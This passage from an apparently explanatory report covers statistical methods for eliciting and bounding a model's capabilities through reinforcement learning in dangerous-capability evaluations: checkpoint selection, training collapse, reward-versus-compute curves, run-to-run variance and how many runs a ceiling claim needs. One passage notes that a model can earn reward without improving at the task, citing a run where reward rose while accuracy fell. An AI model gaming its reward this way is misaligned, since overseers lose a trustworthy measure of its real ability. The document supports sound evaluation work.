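### The OpenThoughts-Agent collapse

Raoof and colleagues documented a collapse as part of OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project for training coding and terminal agents. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on another model's bug-fixing sessions, then trained it on short programming problems. Each update used 64 problems with eight attempts at each. The run's 48 updates took about 46 hours on 24 processors, and they saved a checkpoint every five updates.

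The average reward rose from about 0.47 to a peak near 0.51 around update 35, then fell to about 0.13. By then, roughly 80% of attempts were timing out and earning no reward. The model was writing much longer reasoning and making fewer tool calls. Raoof and colleagues think that because the reward was hard to raise, training favoured working on each problem more thoroughly, which improved the model at first but eventually kept it from finishing in time.

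They released a checkpoint from before the collapse, probably from update 45, judging by its name. On 100 held-out software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each, it scored 33%, against 19% for the model before reinforcement learning. Another of their tables gives 35.7% and 23.7% for what seems to be the same comparison, so the gain was between 12 and 14 points.

Raoof and colleagues do not report the final weights' score on those bugs. If it had fallen in proportion to the training reward, it would have been roughly 5% to 8%. An evaluator who scored only the last checkpoint would then have concluded that reinforcement learning damages this model and that 19%, the score before training, was the best available figure, even though the same run had already produced a model that scored 33%. The evaluator could not have discovered the mistake from the final score alone, but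 would have seen it at once in the reward curve.

The way an evaluator counts timeouts can cause a similar error. Among attempts that finished, the average score fell from 0.652 before training to 0.541 for the good checkpoint, so an evaluator who dropped timeouts as technical faults would have recorded a loss of 11 points instead of a gain of 14. Dividing the overall scores by these averages implies that the share of attempts that finished rose from about 29% to about 61%. The trained model was completing harder attempts that had timed out before training.

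Saving checkpoints often takes little effort and lets the evaluator score several, including some from well before the end of the run, in case the last one is not the best. Training reward alone is not a safe guide to which one is best, because a model can learn to earn reward without getting better at the task. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Rescoring a collapsed checkpoint with a longer time limit also makes sense, since a patient attacker may not care whether an attempt takes thirty minutes or three hours.

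### The curve of reward against compute

Run length raises a further question when training goes well: how much higher would the score have gone with more compute? Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this. They trained mostly on mathematics, held back 1,000 problems from the training set, and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. After an initial phase of about 1,500 GPU-hours, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

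R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the plateau that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A therefore describes how high a recipe can raise the pass rate, while B and C_mid describe how fast it rises.

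The next table gives some of Khatri and colleagues' fitted values for ScaleRL, the recipe they recommend. The last column follows from the formula.

| Run | Plateau A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Share of total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch 768, responses up to about 14,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 90% |
| Batch 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 86% |
| Batch 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 37% |
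| Responses up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 34% |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 74% |

Short trial runs can rank two settings in the wrong order. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run would look far better than the large-batch run, which has made barely a third of its total improvement by then but eventually reaches a higher plateau.

Khatri and colleagues ran the standard recipe three times to see how much the fit varies. The fitted plateau varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. The difference between batches of 512 and 768 is within that margin, but the gain of 0.035 from the largest batch is probably real. Three runs of one unusually stable recipe are weak evidence for a margin, though, and it would be unwise to apply it to a recipe that sometimes collapses.

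Besides batch size, response length and model size, the plateau depended on the numerical precision of the final layer and on the loss, the formula that turns advantages into weight updates. Performance levelled off well below that of GSPO and CISPO when training used the loss from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. With DAPO's loss, increasing the upper clipping limit first raised the plateau and then lowered it. With CISPO, limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same result. Other choices mainly changed how quickly performance improved, including how to average the loss over tokens, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalise long answers.

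The division between choices that affect the plateau and choices that affect speed is not clean. The paper is inconsistent about the method for handling stale rollouts. Its abstract lists this among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix calls it one of the few that shift the plateau. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, every version, including the one with the older method for stale rollouts, reached a plateau within the 0.02 margin, which supports the abstract. But the loss and the 32-bit fix also looked unimportant in that experiment, although both had mattered greatly in the weaker starting recipe. One good choice can apparently make up for the lack of another, so an evaluator with a different recipe cannot use the paper's list to decide which settings are safe to ignore.

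### When a fitted plateau is evidence of a ceiling

An evaluator could stop a run early, fit this curve and report A as the limit. Khatri and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the first part of a run and then continuing to train. Their largest run went to 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. But that run had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, according to the fitted values. The standard recipe had made 90% of its gain by the end of its fitting period. These tests show that the curve can forecast the last part of the gain well, but they offer much less support for a forecast made when the curve has just begun to bend.

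The predicted plateau also depends on the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of the same large run, it predicted a plateau of 1.0, or every problem solved. Starting the fit slightly later lowered the prediction to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a formula in which reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the observed training almost perfectly, with an average R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. According to the study, the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most compute budgets. Before then, a good sigmoid fit cannot show whether there is a plateau, because the sigmoid assumes one.

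A fitted plateau is therefore worth reporting when the curve has visibly flattened, a fit to the earlier part of the run has correctly predicted the later part, and formulas without a plateau fit clearly worse. Even then, the fit should not be used to forecast far beyond the run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute on mathematics, but more variable on coding and planning because training was noisier. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agents to future work. The evidence for smooth curves is thus weakest for the kind of task that a cyber evaluation uses.

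The plateau is also specific to one recipe. Before the 32-bit fix, an evaluator could have fitted an excellent curve with a plateau of 0.52 and a narrow margin of error. Only rounding in the last layer kept the model from reaching 0.61 with the same training data, and training longer under the old recipe would not have revealed this. The curve also may not carry over to other tests, because it describes performance on problems drawn from the same collection as the training set. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on the held-back problems was still improving.

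### Choosing the best run without overstating it

Trying many settings and keeping the highest score also biases the result upward. Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally good configurations, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning configuration will look about 4.6 points better than it is. The average overstatement is 2.5 points with three configurations and 5.6 with twenty.

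How much of the winner's lead is false depends on what caused the scatter. If all of it is evaluation noise, the lead disappears when the evaluator scores the winner again. If some of it is training-run noise, the winning checkpoint really is better than the others, even though its recipe is not. In the first section's notation, the share of the lead that remains on a new test is on average σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²), or about 88% with the invented variances there of 46 for training and 6 for evaluation. This remaining lead counts toward a claim about the ceiling, because an attacker could keep a lucky checkpoint too, but not toward a claim that one recipe beats another.

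The remedy is to choose the configuration and checkpoint on one set of tasks and report the score on another, as OpenAI did in the gpt-oss study when it used Cybench to decide when to stop. Every saved checkpoint counts as a candidate, so ten configurations with nine checkpoints each make ninety candidates. Although neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, the best of ninety will still overstate the model's ability more than the best of ten. The set used for choosing also has to be large enough to tell candidates apart. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when he enlarged the test to 500. For a model that solves about half the tasks, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 tasks and about 2 with 500.

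Raoof and colleagues advise comparing checkpoints by their average score over a set of benchmarks, not by the best of many scores. But in their main tables they report each model's highest score across the agent software they tried, which biases the results slightly upward. An average is the right basis for comparing recipes, but an evaluator who wants to estimate a ceiling should still pick the best checkpoint and then report its score on fresh tasks.

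Too little search biases the result in the other direction, and the error can be much larger. In the text adventures, the model scored 70 points lower with GRPO than with PPO. The study used consistent hyperparameters throughout, so some of that gap may reflect settings that suited PPO better. An evaluator who tries only one configuration runs the same risk. Run length had a similar effect. With PPO, the model reached 54% after 1,000 practice games and 88% after 5,000. Testing on fresh tasks corrects the optimism that comes from picking the best result, but it can't show what an untried setting would have achieved.

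Wang and colleagues searched more systematically, running each algorithm with its default settings and then trying a grid of alternatives until the success rate varied little over the last fifth of training. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms fairly, but it favours steady runs over high scores. In elicitation, an unstable configuration can be the best one if it produces a strong checkpoint before it collapses. Short trials can also mislead, so an evaluator with a limited budget does better to run two or three promising configurations to full length than to run only the early leader.

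## Repeating the run to measure how far results scatter

A full-length run with well-chosen settings still gives only one score, which can't show whether it is typical of the recipe. The direct way to find out is to train again from the same starting model with a new seed and see how much the score changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues took ten training runs on a simulated robot that differed only in their seeds and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like the results of different algorithms.

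### The variance of an average over runs

Suppose an evaluator trains n replicate runs and scores each final checkpoint m times. Every score then has three parts:

score = recipe mean + run effect + evaluation error.

The recipe mean is the average that the recipe would give over an unlimited number of runs. The run effect is the distance between that mean and the true performance of one particular checkpoint, so it stays the same however often the evaluator rescores the checkpoint. The evaluation error is different at every scoring. An average over all the scores contains n run effects but n × m evaluation errors, which gives

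variance of the average = σ_T² / n + σ_E² / (n m),

where σ_T and σ_E are the standard deviations of training-run noise and evaluation noise, as before. The square root of this variance is the standard error of the average. The formula assumes that runs are independent of each other, that scorings are too, and that all the checkpoints are equally noisy to score.

Take a σ_T of 2 points and a σ_E of 3 points, and suppose the evaluator can afford eight scorings in total:

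| Runs | Scorings per run | Variance from training | Variance from evaluation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Each row has eight scorings, so the evaluation column doesn't change. All the improvement comes from spreading those scorings over more runs. With a single run, even a thousand scorings would leave the standard error at 2.0.

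Training usually takes much more compute than scoring, so the bottom row may not be the best choice. If one training run takes as much compute as c scorings, scoring each run about √c × σ_E / σ_T times gives the most precise average for a given compute budget. With c = 16 and the same standard deviations, that is six scorings per run.

This standard error applies to claims about the recipe's average result. For a claim about one checkpoint, only evaluation noise matters. For a claim about a ceiling, the evaluator needs σ_T itself, because it determines how far the best of several runs is likely to be above the average.

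### Separating the two variances

The evaluator can estimate both quantities from one small table of results. For recipe A in the first section's invented figures, where three runs had two scorings each, the steps are:

1. Calculate the variance of the repeated scores within each run, then average over runs. The pairs (42, 46), (53, 49) and (36, 38) have variances of 8, 8 and 2, so σ_E² is about 6.
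2. Calculate the variance of the run averages. For 44, 51 and 37 it is 49.
3. Subtract the evaluation noise that is still in those averages, which is σ_E² / m, or 3. The remainder, 46, estimates σ_T².

An evaluator who skips the third step counts some evaluation noise as training-run noise. The error is small here but can be large when the runs are similar and the test is short. Sometimes the subtraction gives zero or a negative number. Training may still produce different models in that case, but the test was too noisy, or the runs too few, to show a difference.

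### How far one checkpoint's score moves

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of evaluation noise in agents. The researchers tested three models on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, using two kinds of agent software and two temperatures. They scored each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

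Agents' scores are noisy because long attempts can diverge at many points. Bjarnason and colleagues compared attempts at the same bug token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Each attempt then built on its own earlier commands and their results, and could end up with a different approach to the bug. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the bugs in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on more than a third of the bugs.

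Those are the tasks that create evaluation noise, since a task that the model always or never solves adds none. This gives a quick way to estimate σ_E. If a model solves a task with probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). That is also the chance of at least one success in two attempts minus the chance of success in one. For a test of N tasks with one attempt at each,

σ_E² = (pass@2 − pass@1) / N,

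with both rates written as fractions. A model that solves 30% of tasks in one attempt and 40% in two has a σ_E of 3.2 points on a test of 100 tasks. It would have 1.4 points on 500 tasks and 6.3 on 25. The small sets of hard challenges that evaluators use for dangerous capabilities are therefore much noisier than SWE-bench Verified. The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, so it misses disturbances such as an overloaded server that spoils many attempts at once.

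Rescoring a real model shows the same dependence on test size. Raoof and colleagues scored the best checkpoint of their coding agent twice on every benchmark. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on a set of 50 finance tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this noise in any of Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, and in some combinations the standard deviation rose, in one case from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 34.4% to 19.2% in the agent software it had trained with, though Devstral-2 did about equally well at both temperatures. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to reduce noise could therefore underestimate a model's performance by almost half without making the results any more consistent.

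### What replicate training runs have shown

Published replications of language-model training mostly consist of three runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming-contest problems. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should join a group conversation. Raoof and colleagues ran inexact repeats of their coding agent's training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples instead of rewards, so its results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

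| Study | What the model learned | Parameters | Runs | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues | Coding and terminal work | 8 billion | 3 near-replicates | Averages of 19.7%, 21.2% and 21.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Contest programming, no tools | 32 billion | 3 seeds for each of 3 rewards | Standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less |
| Zheng and colleagues | Contest programming, no tools | 7 billion | 3 seeds for each of 3 rewards | Standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
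| Mendi and Bent | When to speak | 8 billion | 3 seeds | Larger than the difference between two rewards |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Reasoning in Greek (supervised) | 35 billion | 3 seeds | Scores of 68.7%, 76.2% and 76.4% |

These spreads include some evaluation noise, because each comes from measured scores.

**The coding agent.** Raoof and colleagues call their runs near-replicates because the recipe varied slightly. One checkpoint came from a different training step, and another run used a different learning rate. The usual learning rate is unclear, because their list of settings gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ while their table of replicates labels that value as the exception. The size of the spread is also uncertain, because their text gives a range of 1.6 points on the three main benchmarks but the averages in their table are 2.0 points apart.

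Most of this spread could be evaluation noise. Based on the published standard errors, each run's average over three benchmarks has an evaluation variance of about 0.85. The variance between the three runs' averages is about 1.12. The difference of 0.27 corresponds to a training-run standard deviation of about half a point, but with only three runs, that estimate is very loose.

Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the average did. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. The run with the lowest score there had the highest on another set of terminal tasks, so the differences partly cancelled in the average. An evaluator interested in one skill needs to know the scatter on tests of that skill, which may be two or three times the scatter of a broad average.

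Even this rough estimate helps interpret Raoof and colleagues' comparison of training data. They trained one model on each of eight collections of tasks, and the models' average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. If runs of a single recipe have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best and worst of eight runs would typically differ by about 3 points. The best collection is clearly better than the rest, since even the weakest of its three near-replicates beat the runner-up's 17.4%. The other seven collections span 3.3 points, about what chance alone would produce, so their order is little evidence that one is better than another.

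Zheng and colleagues varied how strict the reward was in contest programming, and repeated runs for three of the rewards. The loosest of the three required a program to pass only the tests with small inputs, so a correct but slow program could succeed. The strictest required it to pass every test. At 32 billion parameters, the success rate was 61.7% with the loosest reward (standard deviation 0.5 points) and 61.6% with the strictest (standard deviation 0.2 points).

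The two rewards still produced different models. On hard problems, programs ran out of time or memory 17.3% of the time after training with the loose reward and 8.7% after training with the strict one, with standard deviations across seeds of 1.3 and 0.9 points. With three runs each, the difference of 8.6 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between seeds. The rate of wrong answers on hard problems varied much more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points under the strict reward. Overall scores can therefore be stable across runs while results on the hardest tasks, which are often the ones that matter in a dangerous-capability test, vary considerably.

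The smaller model's results scattered about twice as much as the larger model's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to how training starts, which is plausible but not well established. The two models came from different developers and were prepared differently. Each standard deviation was also estimated from only three seeds, so a twofold difference could easily be chance.

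Zheng and colleagues repeated only the runs without tools. They also trained coding agents that worked in a terminal, but didn't repeat those runs, even though each took about 4,100 GPU-hours, compared with about 11,300 for the larger model without tools. Their small standard deviations therefore come from runs in which no commands could time out and no tool outputs could vary.

Mendi and Bent trained a model to decide when to speak, comparing a reward for correct decisions with one that added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured performance with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the moments for speaking and for silence. The untrained model scored 0.536, the model with the plain reward 0.520 and the model with the bonus 0.549. From one run of each, an evaluator might have concluded that the plain reward slightly hurts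 performance and the bonus slightly helps. But when they repeated the plain-reward training with three seeds, those runs differed from each other by more than the two rewards did, so they treat all three scores as indistinguishable.

This instability likely arose because each training step gave the model little to learn from. A typical step used 16 situations with eight attempts at each, and in about 15 of the 16 all eight attempts led to the same decision. That left roughly one useful group of eight, which would differ from seed to seed. Mendi and Bent later increased the share of useful groups to about 13 in 16, but the score did not settle at a higher level, so the shortage of useful groups does not explain why performance failed to improve.

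They conclude that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards. A test with ten thousand items would measure each checkpoint's score very precisely, but comparing one checkpoint per reward would still give a sample size of one per reward. The same reasoning applies to *DAGent*, whose training method for research agents beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 3.0 points at 8 billion parameters. Assuming a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.6 points for both methods, the difference between single runs would have a standard error of 2.3 points, so a gain of 3.0 could well be luck. With three runs of each, the standard error would fall to 1.3 and the gain would be much more convincing.

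**Reasoning in Greek.** Results scattered differently in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where two of the three runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. This looks more like an occasional failure than even variation around a mean. The weak run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. On logic problems it scored 35.6%, while the others scored over 50%.

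Other properties of the model varied little between runs. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. A standard deviation measured on one property therefore cannot be used for another, even when both come from the same runs. The failure to follow the answer format matters especially in a dangerous-capability test, because the low score could partly reflect how the model reported its answers. Rescoring with a more lenient answer parser would show how much of the gap came from formatting.

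### What fixing the seed makes repeatable

Many training programs let the user fix a seed, which makes part of a run repeatable. In the Greek study, as in *DAGent*, the seed determined the data order and the adapter's starting values, so two runs with the same seed, data and software would start from identical weights and train on the same examples in the same order.

A reinforcement-learning run generates most of its training data as it goes, and fixing the seed gives much less control over that data. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts still diverged at temperature 0, where there are no random draws for a seed to control. In training, such differences carry over into later updates.

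Repeating a run with the same seed captures the effects of timing, rounding and any uncontrolled sampling, but not those of data order or starting values. It therefore tends to understate the scatter, so replicate runs should use different seeds. With the fully reproducible software described in the first section, a same-seed repeat would give the same result and so provide no information about scatter.

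Giving two recipes the same seeds makes a comparison fairer when the paired runs stay similar, because the shared randomness cancels in the difference. In agent training, the recipes soon produce different attempts, and the order of the tasks may be the only randomness they still share. It is safer to treat the runs as independent unless the paired results clearly rise and fall together.

Fixing one seed for all experiments can also make a result look more certain than it is. The Greek study used seeds 42, 43 and 44, and scored 76.2% with seed 42 but 68.7% with seed 43. A team that always used one of those two seeds might have reproduced its own score closely, but its reruns would not have shown that the other seed gave a different result.

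### Why an evaluator's own scatter may be larger

Except in the Greek study, the published spreads are mostly a few points or less. Evaluators should be careful about applying them to a typical elicitation run, which differs in several ways from the runs that were measured.

Researchers usually repeat a recipe after they have made it work. Zheng and colleagues built on a recipe from an earlier project and used a small learning rate and tight limits on each update. An evaluator preparing a model for release, by contrast, may be using a new reward on new tasks with little time for tuning. Raoof and colleagues' near-replicates are also a favourable sample, because their main checkpoint came from before that run collapsed. Their 2-point range therefore doesn't include the risk of stopping a run at a bad moment.

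How well the model performs before training also matters. Raoof and colleagues' model started training with an average reward of about 0.47, but in elicitation the important tasks may be ones the model almost never solves. No study in the table above measured scatter from such a low starting point.

Runs that fail outright also tend to go unreported. Suppose nine runs in ten score about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tenth fails and scores about 20%. The standard deviation over all runs is about 9 points. But a set of three runs will contain no failures 73% of the time (0.9 cubed), and a researcher who saw no failures would report a standard deviation of about 2 points. An evaluator who relied on that figure and trained once would have a one-in-ten chance of reporting about 20% for a model that could reach 50%.

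Even without hidden failures, three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If the results of n runs follow a bell curve, the ratio (n − 1)s² / σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the estimated standard deviation and σ the true one. For three runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38, which puts the true standard deviation between 0.52 and 6.3 times the estimate. The Greek study estimated 4.4 points, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The study's lopsided results also make the bell curve doubtful, so even this interval may be too narrow.

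By the same calculation, a reassuring standard deviation of 0.5 points, estimated from three seeds, is compatible with a true value of about 3 points. Five runs would narrow the range to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. An evaluator who has run several similar recipes three times each can also narrow the range without further training by pooling their variances. For Zheng and colleagues' three rewards at one model size, pooling would put the true standard deviation between about 0.64 and 2.2 times the pooled estimate. Pooling requires the recipes to have roughly equal scatter, so a recipe that sometimes collapses should not be pooled with ones that never do.

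## How many runs a claim about a capability ceiling needs

How often an evaluator should repeat a run depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose one run produces a model that scores 41% on a test where 50% would be cause for concern. The evaluator might want to make any of three claims:

- A comparison claim: recipe A beats recipe B on average.
- A repeat claim: another run of the same recipe would also stay below 50%.
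- A ceiling claim: no recipe within a stated budget would take the model above 50%.

Decisions about releasing a model usually depend on the ceiling claim, which is the hardest to support.

### Comparing two recipes

Suppose an evaluator runs each recipe n times, and scores under both recipes have the same run-to-run standard deviation, σ. Each average then has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when the recipes are equally good. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one will fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

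Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Verma uses this formula with a σ of 5 points, the spread in his experiments. The last column shows how many runs a smaller spread would save.

| True difference (points) | Formula at σ = 5 | Verma's figure | Runs per recipe at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.7 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 44 | 7 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 99 | 16 |

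The formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ. If the evaluator has to estimate σ from the same runs, each recipe needs about one more run. Verma writes in one caption that a 5-point gain is defensible with three runs, but this contradicts his own formula. At a σ of 5, three runs per recipe would detect such a gain only about 23% of the time.

A poor estimate of σ can be a bigger problem. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example in which a researcher needs 17 runs per algorithm, but a five-run pilot study could easily underestimate σ by 40% and lead the researcher to use only seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is impractical for most work on large models. When they compared an algorithm with itself, using five runs on each side, a standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). With small samples, bootstrapping over runs was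 worse than that test, producing false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, so they advise against it with fewer than 20 runs.

Reducing σ sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. When Verma switched to a 4-bit number format, σ fell to about a third, and the number of runs needed for one comparison fell from 56 to about seven. But he also retracted an earlier claim, based on one seed, that the 4-bit format matched the quality of the 16-bit one. A change that makes a recipe steadier may also make it weaker, and therefore less useful for finding a ceiling.

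Elicitation seldom needs such fine comparisons. If two recipes differ by 2 points, choosing the worse one lowers the score by only 2 points. Telling them apart at a σ of 5 would take 198 runs, and the evaluator would learn more by using those runs to try other recipes.

### Runs that all stay below the threshold

For a repeat claim, the simplest evidence is a count. Let p be the chance that a run of this recipe ends above the threshold. The chance that n independent runs all stay below it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

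p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives the bound from the same equation, using the example of a reader who has found no typos in the first few pages of a book. His approximation, 3/n, works well for large n, but for three runs it gives an uninformative bound of 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

| Runs so far, all below the threshold | Upper bound for the next run | Upper bound for at least one of ten more runs |
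|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 | 63% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 29 | 10% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |

The 95% in the top row means that one run below the threshold, without other evidence, can't rule out that the recipe crosses it in 19 of 20 runs. It doesn't mean that the next run will probably cross the threshold.

The last column matters because an attacker can train more than once and keep the best result. If each run has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An evaluator who makes only as many runs as the attacker can't bring the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success below 95%, however many runs they each make. To bring the bound for ten attempts below 10%, the evaluator would need 285 runs without a crossing.

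The number of attempts an evaluator should assume depends on the attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker on gpt-oss with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours. That is enough for five runs of 100,000 GPU-hours, 31 of 16,000 or 125 of 4,000, which are run lengths that Khatri and colleagues used. An evaluator has to consider both many short runs, which give more chances of a lucky result, and a few long ones, which may reach a higher plateau.

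An evaluator may also have good reason to think beforehand that a crossing is unlikely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines how to include such knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes before seeing the data. Suppose earlier models suggest that p averages about 10%, and the evaluator expresses this as a Beta(1, 9) distribution. After one run below the threshold, the upper bound is 26%, the same as the table gives for ten runs. The prior counts for nine of those ten runs, so a reader would need to see the grounds for it.

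### Using the distance from the threshold

Counting treats a score of 41% and a score of 49.9% alike. If run results follow a bell curve, the evaluator can also use the distance from the threshold. When the evaluator knows σ, the 95% upper bound for the next run's score is

x̄ + 1.645 × σ × √(1 + 1/n),

where x̄ is the average of the n runs so far. The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the next run, and the 1/n the uncertainty in the average. With one run at 41, the bound is 45.7 if σ is 2 and 52.6 if σ is 5. The same score therefore supports the repeat claim in one case but not in the other. The dividing line is the margin divided by 2.33, so a 9-point margin is enough if σ is below about 3.9. Because the claim concerns measured scores, σ has to include evaluation noise as well as training-run noise.

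When the evaluator has to estimate σ from the same few runs, the bound is much wider. The next table gives the required distance between the average and the threshold, in standard deviations.

| Runs | σ known beforehand | σ estimated from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | No bound possible |
| 2 | 2.01 | 7.73 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.92 |

A second, third or fifth run helps mainly by improving the estimate of σ. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found a similar pattern in 20 runs on each of eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Using more than five seeds narrowed the interval little on most tasks, but on the hardest ones it was still about ±30% with ten.

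Repeated attempts raise this bound too. For the highest of ten further runs, it goes from 45.7 to about 48 if σ is 2, and from 52.6 to about 58 if σ is 5. If the recipe is steady and the margin is 9 points, the ceiling claim could therefore hold even when an attacker repeats the recipe ten times. Counting runs, without using σ, could not establish this from a single run.

All of this assumes that results follow a bell curve, which they may not do near the point where a model starts to acquire a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the models scored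 near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. When questions made up 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored about as well as guessing or better. The two groups also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so they were not just a product of right-or-wrong scoring.

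*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. It found that some skills appear suddenly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learns the attention patterns the task depends on. Neither study used reinforcement learning, and the models were small. But an elicitation run can only reinforce successes the model happens to produce, so a similar split is plausible on tasks the model can barely do.

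A few runs can miss an occasional success, just as they can miss an occasional failure. Suppose four runs in five score about 41 and the fifth scores about 55. Three runs will all land in the lower group 51% of the time. If they score 40, 41 and 42, the estimated σ is 1 and the bell-curve bound for the next run is 44.4, even though one run in five scores about 55. The count-based bound of 63% is valid here because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. An evaluator with only a few runs should report both bounds and explain why a bell curve is or isn't reasonable.

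### Why more seeds cannot establish a ceiling

Repeating one recipe with more seeds can't establish a capability ceiling, because a ceiling claim covers every recipe within an attacker's budget. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a hundred runs without the fix to numerical precision would have given a very precise estimate of the 0.52 plateau without showing that 0.61 was possible.

Varied recipes can reveal such gains. Suppose recipe averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. If an evaluator runs one typical recipe six times, the best run will on average be 2.5 points above that recipe's mean, whereas if the evaluator runs six recipes once each, the best run will on average be 6.8 points above the mean of all recipes. The second plan comes much closer to what a persistent attacker would find.

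How much a model improves can depend on who designs its training. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each try to improve the same 4-billion-parameter model, with three training seeds. In mathematics, the checkpoints that did best on a proxy measure averaged 61.0% for Claude Code and 65.1% for Codex. Based on the published deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so the difference is probably real. In coding, Claude Code led by 71.9% to 63.9%, but Codex's results varied so much that the standard error is about 4 points. Each agent did better in one subject, so an evaluator who used only one agent would have underestimated what the model could do in the other subject.

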